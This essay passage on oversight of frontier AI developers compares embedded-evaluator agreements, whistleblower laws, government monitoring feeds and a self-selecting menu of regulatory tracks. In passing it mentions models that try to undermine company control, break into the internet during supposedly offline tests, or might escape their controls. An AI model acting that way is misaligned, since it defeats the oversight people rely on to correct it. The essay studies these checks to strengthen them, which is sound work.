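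Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a longer project, on whether models try to undermine the company's control over them during training, tests and internal use. The main terms compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under a September pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller study planned for 2027 |
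| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Redactions | Within set categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Special limits on publication | No veto by Anthropic | Nothing learned only from employees unless OpenAI confirms it | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

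Under one of OpenAI's other two agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Under the other, Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it tells outsiders little. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also let the company ask evaluators to delay publication.

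The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap. Transluce will see at least one of these models, which nobody else outside the company can test, but it could not publish anything alarming it found.

The limits on talking to employees may matter just as much. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before the conversation goes far, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The rules are still likely to discourage employees with concerns, who may not want the company to know about the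 conversation. At Boeing, several of the most useful facts would have come from such employees.

The evaluators do have one protection that the FAA's delegates lacked. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and Transluce will publish the access it requested and what the company declined. A refusal is therefore informative, as silence was in the disclosure models, because readers know what the company was asked.

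### Who pays, and who can end the access?

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, though both use computing that the companies provide. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest that the Gujarat auditors had. But someone else must then pay for the work, and a nonprofit funded by donations may struggle to cover every developer. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they check.

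Evaluators can depend on AI developers in ways other than money. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works there, partly to screen for security risks and conflicts of interest. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the terms, and the promise not to veto reports answers part of the criticism. But the objection that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has given METR still stands, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful.

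Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord makes outside evaluation more likely to last but does not make it compulsory. It asks for four layers of checks: a developer's own controls, an internal team that tests them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the others. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

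All four layers end at the company's board. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, much as a warning from Lehman's auditor should have gone to the firm's audit committee. The simplest fix would be to send the same unredacted report to a named government agency. The agency could still fail to read it, and companies might show evaluators less if they knew officials would see everything.

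Officials have some contact with the evaluators. In September, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face took part in a congressional briefing on incidents in which developers lost control of their models. Anthropic has also promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### Protection for employees who speak up

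An employee can tell a government about a danger long before any evaluator arrives, and California's SB 53 now protects some who do. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee every month what they are doing about the report.

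This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happened to find the problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking. The act also sets a high threshold for a catastrophe, so the protection might not have covered someone who reported only Anthropic's January break-in.

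European law is broader in that, since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office has also run a confidential channel for such reports since November 2025. But a report still has to concern a breach, whereas a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the United States in May 2025 would also have protected reports of serious dangers that broke no existing rule. That wider protection matters because the law allowed Boeing's employees to withhold much of what they kept from the FAA.

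None of these laws helps when no employee has noticed the danger. They also do little about the main practical reason employees stay silent, which is that those who speak up often lose their careers even when the law is on their side. Rewards seem to help in health care, but there they can be paid out of money that the government lost and then recovers. An employee who warns that a model might escape its controls is warning of a loss the government has not yet suffered, so there is no obvious sum from which to pay a reward.

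### A direct view of the company's own monitoring

Governments could also receive data directly from the systems a developer uses to monitor its models. Oversight of American share trading already works somewhat like this. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokers fund and the SEC oversees, collects automated reports of trades and searches them with software for signs of manipulation, because there are far too many for people to read.

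The equivalent for AI might be an automatic alert to officials whenever a model connects to the internet in a test that was supposed to be offline. They could then learn of the problem within hours, possibly before the company's managers. This remedy is the best suited to incidents like the break-ins documented in Anthropic's unread test records.

A feed of this kind contains only what someone thought to look for. Anthropic's first search of its test records missed a set of runs with internet access, and a government using the same search would have missed them too. The standard formats that software needs would worsen the problem, as they do with written reports. Records can also go unexamined, as Archegos's positions did in the European swap databases.

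A less obvious risk is that developers would monitor less. If every alert went to the government and brought questions, a company could avoid the questions by switching off the alert. Any such scheme would therefore need a minimum standard for what developers must monitor, and someone to check that they met it. It would also need to protect customers' conversations and secure the data well enough that the government did not become the easiest place to steal it from.

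### Offering companies a choice of rules

In March 2026, the economist Roland Fryer proposed in the *Wall Street Journal* that companies be offered a menu of rules instead of uniform disclosure rules, with the menu designed so that each company's choice reveals how risky it is. He argued that uniform disclosure rules produce paperwork without revealing which companies are dangerous, and that they can backfire. After Illinois banned discriminatory AI in hiring, he wrote, some employers dropped algorithms that had judged applicants on merit better than people did, because the legal risk was too high.

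Suppose two developers look identical to the regulator. One is careful and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion accident in a given year. The other is risky and has a 10 percent chance. Each knows which it is. The regulator offers both the same two tracks:

- Track A has light rules, but a certified auditor sees everything. The audit costs the company $50 million, and if the auditor reports a hidden danger, the company pays a $2 billion penalty. The auditor catches 80 percent of risky companies and wrongly accuses 1 percent of careful ones.
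- Track B has no audit, but the company pays for the whole $10 billion of damage if an accident happens, even if it was not negligent.

Each developer compares its expected costs for the year:

| | Track A | Track B | Cheaper track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | $50m + 1% × $2bn = $70m | 1% × $10bn = $100m | A |
| Risky developer | $50m + 80% × $2bn = $1,650m | 10% × $10bn = $1,000m | B |

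The careful developer chooses the audit and the risky one avoids it, so the regulator can tell them apart without asking either company to admit how risky it is. Economists call this self-selection. It can work where a regulator can't learn anything from a company's silence, because each company has to pick one track or the other.

With these numbers, the penalty on track A has to be between about $1.2 billion and $5 billion. If it is lower, the risky developer will choose track A and risk the audit. If it is higher, even a 1 percent chance of a false accusation will keep the careful developer off track A. To find that range, the regulator doesn't need to know which company is risky, but it does need a reasonable idea of how much damage an accident would do, how likely each type of company is to cause one, what the audit costs and how often the auditor is wrong.

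The accuracy of the audit is probably the weakest point. If the auditor caught only 15 percent of risky companies, the penalty would have to exceed $6.3 billion to deter them. A penalty that large would also make the careful developer avoid the audit, so no penalty could separate careful developers from risky ones. Audits that can rule out serious deception do not exist yet for AI, so a regulator would have trouble estimating their accuracy.

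Track B also works only if companies can pay for the accidents they cause. A company that can pay at most $5 billion will treat a $10 billion accident as a $5 billion one, because bankruptcy would spare it the rest. The careful developer's expected cost on track B then falls to $50 million, less than the $70 million it would pay on track A, so both companies choose B and the regulator learns nothing from their choice. Some of the disasters people fear from AI would cost far more than any developer could pay.

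Companies must also know their own risk, and Anthropic's incidents suggest that they sometimes do not. If neither developer in the example knew its own type, both would face the same average costs and make the same choice.

Even when the menu works, officials learn only that a company is risky, not what the danger is, and no auditor examines the companies that choose track B. This may be acceptable for ordinary accidents, since companies that expect to pay for the damage have a reason to be careful. For a catastrophe, it seems wrong to leave the risky companies unaudited. The regulator could send supervisors to any company that chose track B, but companies would expect this and take it into account when choosing. The menu is therefore more promising for moderate harms that are easy to price than for the worst risks of frontier AI.

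### Which remedies would also make governments act sooner?

Most of these remedies shorten the knowledge lag and leave the action lag alone:

| Remedy | Effect on the knowledge lag | Effect on the action lag |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Shorter, if officials ask good questions | Shorter, if officials use their powers |
| Embedded evaluators | Shorter once they publish or brief officials | None directly |
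| Whistleblower protection | Shorter for dangers an employee has recognised | None directly |
| Monitoring data | Shorter for dangers that the monitors detect | Shorter only if an alert triggers a required step |
| A menu of rules | Shows which company is risky, but not why | Liability may change a company's behaviour without any official acting |

A better-informed government can still wait to act, as the SEC did with Lehman and the Federal Reserve did with Silicon Valley Bank. If an evaluator had told the US government in July that a model might have crossed a warning threshold, no law would have specified what officials should do next.

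Governments can shorten the action lag by deciding the response in advance. Since the early 1990s American law has required bank supervisors to take set steps when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels, which leaves them less room to hesitate. But this works only if capital is measured accurately. Silicon Valley Bank didn't reach the trigger in time because the capital rules let it leave out most of the losses on its securities. A trigger for AI would have to rely on much less settled measures. METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same evidence about faster research, and both were unsure how to interpret it.

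The other way is to make the developer wait while the evidence is unclear. Wills's power to delay a release would do this, much as the FAA can withhold a certificate. But it would also hold back safe models whenever officials were slow or overcautious. And it would do little about a model the developer was already using internally, unless supervisors could also restrict that use.
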